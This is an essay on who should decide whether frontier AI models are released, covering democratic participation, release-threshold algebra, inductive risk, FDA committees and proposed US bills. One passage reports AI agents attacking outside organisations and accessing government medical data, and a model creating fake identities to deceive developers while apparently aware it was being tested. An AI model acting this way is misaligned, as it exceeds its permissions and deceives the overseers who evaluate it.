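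Giving affected people a say need not mean giving them equal votes. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if people have a right to participate because their interests are at stake, and some have more at stake than others, it is far from obvious that their rights should be equal. A patient whose hospital could lose its records has more to lose than someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for recipes. Her greater stake is a better argument for giving her extra votes than the claim that she understands the danger better, which Estlund's argument makes risky. He is wary of such claims even from victims of injustice, because experiencing an injustice may also distort judgement, though he is less sure of this than of his case against similar claims by the educated.

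### Steingrüber and Baum on coercion

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine how a democratic procedure could justify a decision about AI. They focus on alignment, which means making AI systems act on appropriate values, and ask who should choose those values. We could defer to moral theories or moral experts, or let the people affected decide.

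Supporters of democracy start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about which considerations are relevant to a decision, how much each should weigh, whether such questions have a single correct answer, and how anyone would find it. If someone could show that a set of values was correct, that would justify building it into a system that other people have to use. Nobody can, so supporters hope to justify the values politically, on the grounds that they are legitimate because the people who live with them helped to choose them.

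This assumes that imposing values without such a procedure wrongs people. Steingrüber and Baum consider whether the wrong might be illegitimate authority or coercion. Authority is the power to issue commands that give others a reason to act, as a teacher does with pupils, while coercion restricts what people are free to do. The two authors find coercion more promising because AI systems seldom command anybody. A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed, for example, limits how fast its passenger can travel without ordering the passenger to slow down.

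The argument from coercion favours democracy only if four things are true: the values built into an AI system can coerce people, the coercion is unjustified, a democratic procedure can justify it, and rule by experts cannot prevent it. Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four.

Whether an AI system coerces its users depends on whether they can go elsewhere. An assistant that refuses to order meat doesn't coerce a user who can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop, but it might if it had become the standard way to buy food. The people who chose its values would then be the ones coercing users, much as someone can coerce a partner by controlling their bank account.

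It is also awkward to claim that nobody can be certain about values and then assume that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum think people may be able to avoid this problem by being more certain about some values than others. A harder problem is that experts might have a justification of their own. One rule for acting under moral uncertainty, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", weights each moral view by how likely it is to be right. If a panel gave 60% to a view that scored a release at +10 and 40% to one that scored it at −20, the total would be −2 and the panel would hold the model back. At 70% and 30%, the total would be +1 and the panel would release it. Reasonable people could dispute those percentages as easily as they dispute the values, so the rule seems only to move the disagreement from the values to the percentages.

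Democratic procedures have difficulties too. Somebody must decide who votes and how, and people may reasonably reject those rules before the first vote. The participants may also agree on so little that someone else has to fill in the details and ends up imposing choices on them, which the procedure was supposed to prevent. Experts could avoid coercing anyone by always keeping several AI systems with different values available. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and democratic procedures may each be insufficient on their own.

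The same gap exists when setting the threshold for releasing an AI system, but not when estimating the probability of harm, because that estimate can be right or wrong regardless of anyone's values. Technical experts don't specialise in moral questions, so they also have a weaker claim to fill the gap than Steingrüber and Baum's moral experts would have.

A choice of several AI systems does little for people outside the market. If five developers release models and one developer is careless, a hospital's patients are exposed to the danger from that developer's model even if they use another. The participants also can't settle for a minimal agreement, because a model is either released or not. If a release requires everyone's consent, one objector can block it, and if a halt requires everyone's consent, the developer can refuse and release the model anyway. A workable procedure needs a default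 and a voting rule, and people will disagree about both.

### Whether an optional product coerces anyone

Users can usually decline an AI product, as developers reasonably point out, but they have less choice once an employer requires it or a benefits office handles claims only through it. Such requirements usually come some time after launch, so they are a better argument for public control over how institutions adopt AI than for public control over its release.

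The developers' answer does not apply to the hospital patient, who never chose the product. Even so, "coercion" may be the wrong word for her position, because she can still do whatever she did before. Her complaint is instead that she is exposed to a risk, which needs a different argument.

The law already deals with that complaint against drivers through speed limits, licensing and insurance rules, without giving pedestrians a vote on each journey. The comparison is a much better argument for public rules on AI releases than for a public vote on each one.

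### What experts may fail to notice

These arguments would work even if the public knew nothing useful, but the American philosopher John Dewey thought it knew a good deal. In the 1920s the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern life was too complicated for citizens to form a worthwhile opinion on every public question. He preferred government by experts, with the public stepping in through votes, strikes or boycotts to support whoever was upholding the rules. Dewey answered that a government of experts who don't hear from the masses about their needs becomes an oligarchy run for the few. He would leave the research to experts, but he thought ordinary people had to be able to judge what the findings meant for their common concerns. In his example, the wearer of a shoe knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

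Some developers now partly agree with Dewey. They invite outsiders to red-team their systems, which means trying to make them misbehave so that developers can find their weaknesses. In August 2023, leading developers took part in a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. In February 2024, organisers in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined such attacks with tests of AI systems on matters important in Black people's lives. A security engineer could easily miss an answer that residents would recognise at once as insulting or useless.

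Participants can find faults without having a say in what is done about them. A company can turn their complaints into a statistic, such as the percentage of answers that break its policy, and then decide alone what percentage is acceptable. Lippmann would not have objected to that. Dewey's position implies that the participants should also discuss what counts as a fault and how much it matters.

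His example has a limit, because a wearer learns that a shoe pinches only after putting it on. Similarly, a model that can break encryption hurts nobody until an attacker uses it. The public's experience is therefore most useful for deciding whether to widen access, change safeguards or withdraw a product, and least useful for deciding on the first release of a model with a new and dangerous ability.

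### How far experts and the public disagree

Who decides would matter less if experts and the public wanted the same things. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and compared them with a sample of 1,013 AI experts (Rossi, 2026, *When experts and the public see AI differently*). *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClean, 2025) reports the main results.

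| View | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

If panel members voted according to their general attitude to AI, people who are more concerned than excited would outvote the rest on about 53% of eleven-member panels drawn at random from the public. On panels of the same size drawn at random from the experts, they would do so about 0.3% of the time.

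Pew Research Center asked about AI in general, and someone who worries about AI could still approve a particular model with good safeguards. The experts' optimism might come from knowledge, self-interest or the enthusiasm that drew them to the field, and the percentages don't show which. Pew also cautions that the expert results represent only the experts who responded. Polls collect unreflective opinions on a fixed set of options, as *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) explains, so the public's answers may be less settled than they look. People who spent several days on the question might become more or less worried.

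Experts and the public disagree more about some effects of AI than others. Rossi reports gaps of about 30 percentage points over jobs and 28 over arts and entertainment, but much smaller ones over trust and social cohesion, where neither group is optimistic. According to Pew Research Center, both groups want more personal control over AI and worry that regulation will fall short. A panel of experts might therefore judge a model that damages trust between people almost as harshly as a panel of citizens would, but be much more lenient towards one that replaces workers.

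In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively (The Next Web, 2026). Evidently, not everyone who distrusts the companies wants officials to take over. A citizens' assembly would be an alternative to both, but these figures don't show whether people would trust one more.

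### Who counts as affected

Giving everyone affected a say requires working out who is affected, and that depends on the decision itself. Releasing a model affects the people it harms, while withholding it affects the people it would have helped. To avoid prejudging the decision, the political theorist Robert Goodin would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the all-affected principle, and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of determining who should decide. For a powerful AI model, Goodin's reading would include practically everyone on Earth.

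Some theorists would include only the people whom a decision coerces. This keeps the group manageable but excludes strangers whom the decision puts at risk, who have the best claim to be included. Others would give people more influence the more they have at stake, which is fairer but gives a lot of power to whoever measures the stakes.

An assembly of Americans would represent about 4% of the world's population. That falls well short of giving everyone affected a say, but it is better than the realistic alternative of leaving the decision to a handful of executives. Still, foreigners may gain little from the change. A company that sells abroad has a reason to care about its foreign customers, whereas American voters may have none. Foreigners who are not customers can't count on either the company or the voters, so they would need their own seats in the assembly or an international agreement.

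### Minorities under majority votes

A majority can also impose risks on a minority within the same society. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that people who share an interest, such as freedom from harassment, may still fail to recognise a threat to it that only a marginalised group experiences. If 90 out of 100 people enjoyed an image generator and the other 10 were harmed by the fake pornography it produced, a majority vote would approve its release.

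Quadratic voting is meant to correct this by measuring how strongly people feel. Each voter has a budget of credits to use across many issues, and casting a number of votes on one issue uses the square of that number in credits. The ten people at risk might use 100 credits each to cast ten votes each, for a total of 100. If the other 90 cared only enough to use one credit each, they would cast 90 votes and lose. But if they used four credits each, they would cast two votes each, for a total of 180, and win. Cohen and Suzor observe that the method doesn't restrain a majority that strongly opposes equal treatment.

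Constitutions deal with this problem by preventing some rights from being voted away. A release rule could likewise forbid models that fail to meet certain protections, however popular they are. Cohen and Suzor would also let people challenge decisions after they are made, which requires groups able to organise, a separation of powers, and information from sources other than the company. A panel of experts wouldn't automatically protect minorities either, since engineers can also outvote a minority, or the panel may include nobody who knows that the problem exists.

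### Who gets the stakeholder seats

Reserving seats for affected groups would help minorities, but organisations with paid staff can fill those seats more easily because they can supply candidates, write submissions and attend every meeting. Cohen and Suzor note that civil society groups often lack both money and technical expertise. A trade association whose members expect to make millions from a release can therefore send someone more easily than scattered people who might each lose a little. Groups that oppose a release can capture seats too. A translators' union, for example, might represent translators well but poorly represent the refugees who need cheap translation.

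The developer itself may be the most successful at steering public participation. Cohen and Suzor describe how companies tend to keep control of the process, choose the questions and leave out contentious matters. Anthropic, for instance, recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for how its Claude models should behave, not on whether to release them. Lin warns of "democracy washing", in which the label "democratizing AI" shields a practice from scrutiny. A company may use the phrase to mean only that more people can use its product, so that releasing a model counts as democratic even if nobody outside the company had a say in it. *Democratic AI is Possible* proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging such efforts, which should make it harder to pass off a consultation as a transfer of power.

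Choosing members by lot makes capture much harder, because no organisation can arrange to be picked. But a lottery can easily miss small groups. If 1% of the population faces a particular danger, an assembly of a hundred people has a 37% chance of including none of them. Organisers could fill most places by general lottery and a few by separate lotteries within the groups most at risk, such as patients at hospitals with outdated computers. This would give those patients a member without letting an association choose who it is.

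## The case for splitting the decision between experts and public authorities

An assembly chosen by lot can represent the people whom a release endangers, but its members can't do the work engineers do to measure how often a model's safeguards fail. Many people therefore propose dividing the decision. Experts would estimate how likely a release is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and a public body that answers to voters would decide whether to accept the risk.

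This idea is familiar from the regulation of chemicals. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the US National Research Council told agencies to distinguish between assessing a risk (finding out how dangerous a substance is) and managing it (deciding what to do). In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, suggests a similar split for AI, in which the public would define values and priorities and experts would put them into practice. He cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set guardrails for AI. This lends some support to giving experts a role, but it is a problem for an arrangement that also relies on officials.

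Philosophers have another reason to split the decision. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, expertise or public acceptance. They add that automation can give power to people whom nobody authorised. For example, when American courts used COMPAS to rate the risk of freeing defendants before trial, they gave its maker, Northpointe, some influence over who stayed in jail. If the decision were split, experts would work under a mandate from a public body, and that body would keep the choices that depend on values.

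### The release threshold

A little algebra shows which parts of the decision depend on values. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if all goes well and a harm H if it doesn't, that the probability of harm is p, and that holding the model back brings neither. The expected value of releasing it is

(1 − p)B − pH.

Release is worthwhile if this is greater than zero, which is the same as saying that

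p < B/(B + H).

The right-hand side is the release threshold. If B is 1 and H is 99, the threshold is 1/100, so society should accept a probability of harm of up to 1%. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so both could be measured in dollars, lives or any other shared unit.

Suppose that the developer keeps all of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. Its H is then 9.9, and its threshold is 1/10.9, or about 9%. If the probability of harm is 5%, releasing the model gives the developer an expected gain of about 0.46 and society an expected loss of 4. The developer would release the model even if it estimated the risk accurately and reasoned correctly.

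This result depends on the developer's share of the benefit as well as its share of the harm. A company that kept 5% of the benefit and bore 10% of the harm would have a threshold of about 0.5%, which is too cautious. The economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created, and that consumers got most of the rest. If AI is similar, a developer is too reckless only if it bears less than about 2.2% of the harm.

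The developer may well bear less than that. A hospital that loses its records will rarely be able to prove which model the attacker used, so the developer may never pay anything. A company also cannot pay out more than it is worth, so in the largest disasters its share of the harm shrinks as the harm grows. The case for having someone other than the developer set the threshold is therefore strongest for harms that are hard to trace or too large to compensate.

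Experts can estimate the probability p of a disaster, how many deaths it might cause and how much money a model might save, but no test can determine how much money to set against a death. One public body might give the harm double weight because its victims never agreed to the risk, which would lower the threshold from 1% to about 0.5%. Another might raise the threshold because it gave great weight to patients waiting for new treatments. The two bodies could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to release the model.

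### Jackson's argument against leaving the threshold to OpenAI

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but finds it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one to make it. He points out that OpenAI's agents have repeatedly attacked outside organisations, and that the company seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

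Jackson's main argument would apply even to a developer with a clean record. A company has a strong financial incentive to offer the best model available, and some users responded to OpenAI's announcement by promising to switch to Anthropic. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta are behind, so they have a strong incentive to launch whatever they have, even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly. Jackson concludes that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

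The formula shows why one cancelled launch is weak evidence against him. If a model has a 20% chance of causing serious harm, a developer with a 9% threshold and one with a 1% threshold will both hold it back. They will act differently only when the risk lies between those figures, and outsiders can't tell from the cancellation which threshold the company used.

Jackson also mentions a report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published on the day of OpenAI's announcement. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. But customers already had GPT-6 Astra by then, and the institute could only publish its findings. This is a reason to give somebody outside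 the company the power to stop a release. Jackson assumes a government should hold that power, but his argument would support an independent commission or an assembly equally well.

### Why the split is never clean

The main objection to dividing the decision is that experts can't estimate a risk without making value judgements of their own. The philosopher Richard Rudner set out the basic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

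Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists start making these judgements long before they reach a conclusion. In one example, pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from rats that had been given dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and disagreed about which slides showed cancer. A pathologist has to decide how to classify the doubtful slides, and the slides alone don't determine the answer. Counting them as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy makes it look safer and may lead to deaths.

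Tests of AI agents also produce doubtful cases. Suppose testers watch a model carry out 1,000 tasks. In 8 of them it clearly exceeds its instructions, and in another 12 it does something the user might not have permitted. The failure rate is 2% if the testers count the doubtful cases as failures and 0.8% if they don't. If a public body has set the limit at 1%, the testers have in effect decided whether the model can be released, and the public body may never learn that the testers had a choice.

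If a model completes 299 tasks without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, as long as the tasks are independent and resemble real use. They need 459 tasks without a failure to say so with 99% confidence. Statistics can't determine which level of confidence is enough, because that depends on how the burden of more testing compares with the harm of releasing a dangerous model.

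Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The testers could report that the failure rate was between 0.8% and 2% and explain why. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one, and must have judged the evidence for it sufficient. Rudner was right, but a range still hides fewer disputable choices than a single number does. The range can't be too wide, though, because an estimate of between 0% and 50% wouldn't help a public body decide.

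A more useful reply is to let the public body set the standard of proof before the tests begin. Legal systems already do this. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a civil claim usually requires much less, and jurors apply these standards but don't choose them. For AI, a public body could require testers to count doubtful cases as failures whenever people might die, use 99% confidence, and presume a model is dangerous until the developer shows otherwise. The National Research Council recommended something like this in 1983. It recognised that risk assessors constantly have to make choices that science can't settle, and wanted agencies to write guidelines for them in advance. It also advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation from the people who act on their findings.

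Guidelines can't cover every choice testers make, such as which attacks to try and when to stop. But a public body can require testers to disclose these choices and show how different ones would have changed the result, or it can hire a second team to repeat the work. Rudner and Douglas undermine Rose's picture, in which experts simply implement the public's values, but they don't show that experts may as well make the whole decision. Choosing how to count 12 doubtful tasks gives testers some power over the outcome, but much less than choosing how many deaths to risk would.

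### How the FDA uses expert committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell new medicines, has long used a split like this. Before a difficult decision, it can convene an advisory committee made up mostly of outside doctors, scientists and statisticians, usually with a consumer representative and often a patient. The company and the agency's staff present their evidence, members of the public can speak, and the committee votes on questions the FDA has written. The agency then makes the decision and can overrule the vote.

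Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, examined 376 FDA advisory committee meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which the committee voted, and found that the FDA's final action went against the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. The agency was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those disagreements and more lenient in the rest. It was more likely to disagree when the committee was divided.

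Daval and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Health Forum*, found a different pattern when they looked only at prescription drugs, between 2010 and 2021. The FDA approved 97% of new drugs after a favourable vote and about a third after an unfavourable one. Part of the difference probably comes from how long the researchers followed each application, because a company can return with better evidence after an early rejection. In either case, the votes influence the agency without binding it, which is what splitting the decision requires.

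However, the FDA doesn't separate facts from values neatly. It often asks committees whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which invites the experts to apply their own values. Its officials also sometimes change the standard of proof. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen that had appeared to work in one large trial and failed in another. The FDA asked whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway, because it reduced deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three members of the committee then resigned.

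A public authority is entitled to accept weaker evidence when people have a fatal disease and few alternatives. That is a judgement about which mistake is worse, and splitting the decision leaves that judgement to the authority. But the FDA hadn't asked the committee about the new standard, so it looked as though officials had chosen the standard to fit the result. A rule for AI releases should therefore fix the standard before anyone sees the test results, and require officials to explain any change publicly.

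### Two advisory bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act creates one body for scientific advice and another for the views of stakeholders. The European Commission selects the experts on the scientific panel, who must be independent of AI developers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, they can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission can then evaluate the model and, if it finds a serious enough problem, restrict or withdraw it.

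The advisory forum includes large and small companies, academics and civil society groups. It can give opinions and recommendations to the Commission and to the board of member states' representatives, but it has no equivalent of the qualified alert. If a charity told the forum about a danger to disabled people, the forum couldn't formally trigger an evaluation. The Commission appoints the forum's members, so it has some control over which stakeholders it hears from.

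Neither body can block a model. The Commission decides, and it answers to voters only indirectly, since national governments nominate the commissioners and the European Parliament approves them. This splits the decision between experts and a public authority, but the experts have a more definite role than the public does.

### Who could block a release under the bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). They differ over who tests the models and what happens before a launch.

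| Proposal | Who tests models | Who can block a release | Does a developer need approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The Commerce Department | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government, by withholding approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | The model must meet government standards, and the Secretary can stop it |

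Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes close to setting the release threshold. It defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

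The July text also defines a catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These thresholds are far below those in OpenAI's own framework, so legislators would consider a much wider range of disasters than the company does.

But the text doesn't specify how to weigh the benefits against the harms. It leaves that to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomes this because outside specialists would make the technical decisions and could keep their methods up to date. But deciding whether benefits outweigh a catastrophic risk is only partly technical, and Stone and Mittelstadt would ask what entitles a private organisation to do it. The new regulator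 could answer them by setting the weights in its rules for assessments. The July text requires it to publish draft rules and take comments, so the wider public could object but not vote.

A verification organisation couldn't block a release itself. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version, an organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and could renew the longer order only with a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary could use this power only against present or impending catastrophes, so a developer could apparently still release a model whose risks outweighed its benefits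 if no catastrophe seemed imminent.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before any launch. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, he had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress's failures over social media showed what happens when it lets technology companies regulate themselves. Requiring approval matters most when the regulator falls behind, because an overworked regulator would delay a launch under MONITOR, whereas under FRONTIER the launch would go ahead unless somebody intervened in time.

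Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would have government evaluators test models both before internal use and before release, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that no industry gets to police itself and that AI shouldn't be an exception. Maloy puts it more mildly, saying developers should show that they have done the necessary preparation before a system goes into wide use.

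All three bills would therefore give the final say to the executive branch. Two would give independent experts a formal role but no veto. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the bills gives a vote to affected groups or a citizens' assembly, so the public would have to rely on the officials it elects.

### Requiring scientists and the public to agree

Another way to divide the decision is to require both experts and the public to agree. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the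 most cited AI researchers.

Requiring both scientists and the public to approve superintelligence would prevent either group from going ahead over the other's objections. This would protect people from experts who consider a risk worth taking on their behalf and from voters who don't understand the risk. However, it would also block more projects that would have turned out well than requiring only one group's approval. If scientists and the public would each approve 70% of the worthwhile projects, and judged independently, they would both approve only 49%.

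That drawback is easier to justify for superintelligence, where a mistake could be permanent, than for a routine chatbot update. The statement covers development, so it would apply well before a company had anything to release. It doesn't specify who would measure the consensus and the buy-in. The result could depend on whether the survey is of AI researchers or of AI safety specialists, and on whether the public is consulted through a poll or a referendum. Scientists would also have to decide what counts as "safely", so Rudner's objection applies here too.

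### Slow regulators

A review modelled on drug regulation could be too slow for AI. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a ten-month review would have approved models that the company had already replaced several times. Andrew Freedman, the co-founder of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for any law to keep up, and that freezing rules in place won't work.

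Freedman and King both think competing verifiers would solve this problem, because they could change their methods without waiting for Congress. King also points out that the July bill's own threshold could become outdated. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and lets the regulator raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the bill won't cover them.

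A public evaluator could also work quickly if it had enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that relies on CAISI to assess models, and warns that the assessment requirement would be effective only if the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. But the institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

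Deadlines can damage the review. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data. If their finding is right, a regulator with a deadline needs enough staff to meet it without rushing, and the power to extend it when test results are worrying. If the developer could launch without approval once the deadline passed, it would have a reason to answer the regulator's questions slowly.

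Delay is sometimes worthwhile. Suppose again that the benefit B is 1 and the harm H is 99, and that waiting a month loses a tenth of the benefit. Waiting is worthwhile if the extra testing and repairs reduce the probability of harm by more than about 0.1 percentage points, so a reduction from 0.7% to 0.5% would easily justify it. The developer who bears only a tenth of the harm would want a reduction about nine times as large. A developer who complains that a regulator is too slow may therefore be honest about how the delay affects its own interests but wrong about whether the delay is worthwhile for everyone.

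Hashim and colleagues see a more immediate problem in the SAFE AI Act. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could stop an obviously dangerous model but would not yet have the evaluators who might find less obvious dangers.

### Captured regulators and political pressure

Companies can influence a regulator before it exists by helping to write the law. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to legislators, and argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. This is a bad sign for how the rest of the industry will lobby, since Anthropic presents itself as unusually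 concerned with safety.

Capture can also happen in a single case. After the FDA approved Biogen's drug aducanumab, two House committees investigated and reported in 2022 that the agency had worked unusually closely with the company, including on a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. Developers of frontier AI may find it even easier to get close to their regulators, because few companies are involved and few people outside them have the relevant skills.

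A captured regulator may be worse than letting the company decide for itself. People who know that OpenAI approved its own model will treat the approval with some suspicion, but they may relax if a government agency has approved it. But splitting the decision makes capture harder to hide. If an independent panel publishes its estimate of the risk and the public body has already published its threshold, a company has to influence both of them or persuade officials to approve a model whose published risk estimate exceeds the threshold.

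The July version of FRONTIER includes some protections of this kind. Verification organisations would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether they remained so. The bill does less to protect the regulator from politicians. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the responsible official in a single line of its definitions. That line has the Commerce Secretary appoint the official but sets no fixed term and gives no protection from dismissal.

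A dispute over emergency contraception in the United States shows how political pressure can affect an expert agency's decisions. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls under 17 buy Plan B One-Step without a prescription, because its scientists had concluded that girls that age could use it safely. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled the agency, saying the company hadn't provided enough evidence about the youngest girls who might take it. In 2013 a federal judge called her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the FDA to make emergency contraception available without age limits.

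Sebelius asked for more evidence instead of openly arguing that the benefits mattered less than the FDA thought. Her request was a value judgement that looked like a scientific one. A Commerce Secretary could do the same to punish an unfriendly AI company, by demanding test after test, or could help a friendly one by accepting weak tests. Setting the standard of proof in advance makes both tactics easier to expose.

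Courts protect better against the first tactic than the second. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer whose model the Secretary suspends can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. The developer can then go to court. The bill's summary describes no similar procedure for a hospital that thinks the Secretary should have suspended a model and didn't. Congress could narrow the gap by requiring the Secretary to respond publicly, within a few days, whenever a verification organisation reports an imminent catastrophic risk, and by letting people endangered by the model challenge a refusal to act.

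## Do experts foresee the effects of a release better than others?

Splitting the decision gives experts the job of estimating how likely a release is to cause harm. This makes sense only if their estimates are more accurate than other people's, or at least if groups of experts are right more often than groups of other people.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question. He assumed that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, larger groups are right more often, and a very large group is almost certain to be right.

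Take three experts who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. For any odd number of voters n, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For fifteen of these experts, it comes to about 95%.

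Members of the public can do nearly as well with much less knowledge. If 1,001 people are each right 52% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but if each is right 48% of the time, it is right only about 10% of the time. The same drop of four percentage points, from 70% to 66%, would take the fifteen experts from 95% to about 90%. Nobody knows in advance whether members of the public would be right 52% or 48% of the time on a question about a new model, and one misleading news story could lower their accuracy from the first figure to the second. A large uninformed vote is therefore riskier than a small expert one.

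Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all fifteen experts share a blind spot and get the answer wrong together. Their majority is then right only 76% of the time (0.8 × 95%). Adding more experts could raise this to at most 80%, because there would still be a 20% chance that they were all wrong together.

Shared blind spots are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the things that make voters err together, and it rejects as untenable the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* notes that the members of many expert panels all judge the same evidence. As such a panel grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If fifteen specialists all read the same test report from a developer, a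 second set of tests would probably help more than a sixteenth specialist.

Members of the public share blind spots too, since most learn about a new model from the same few headlines. The same 20% chance of a shared error would lower the larger group's chance of being right from 90% to 72%.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether attackers will use a model to break into hospitals within a year. There may be no correct answer to whether the model's benefits justify that danger, so the theorem can't settle who should set the release threshold.

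### Tetlock's experts

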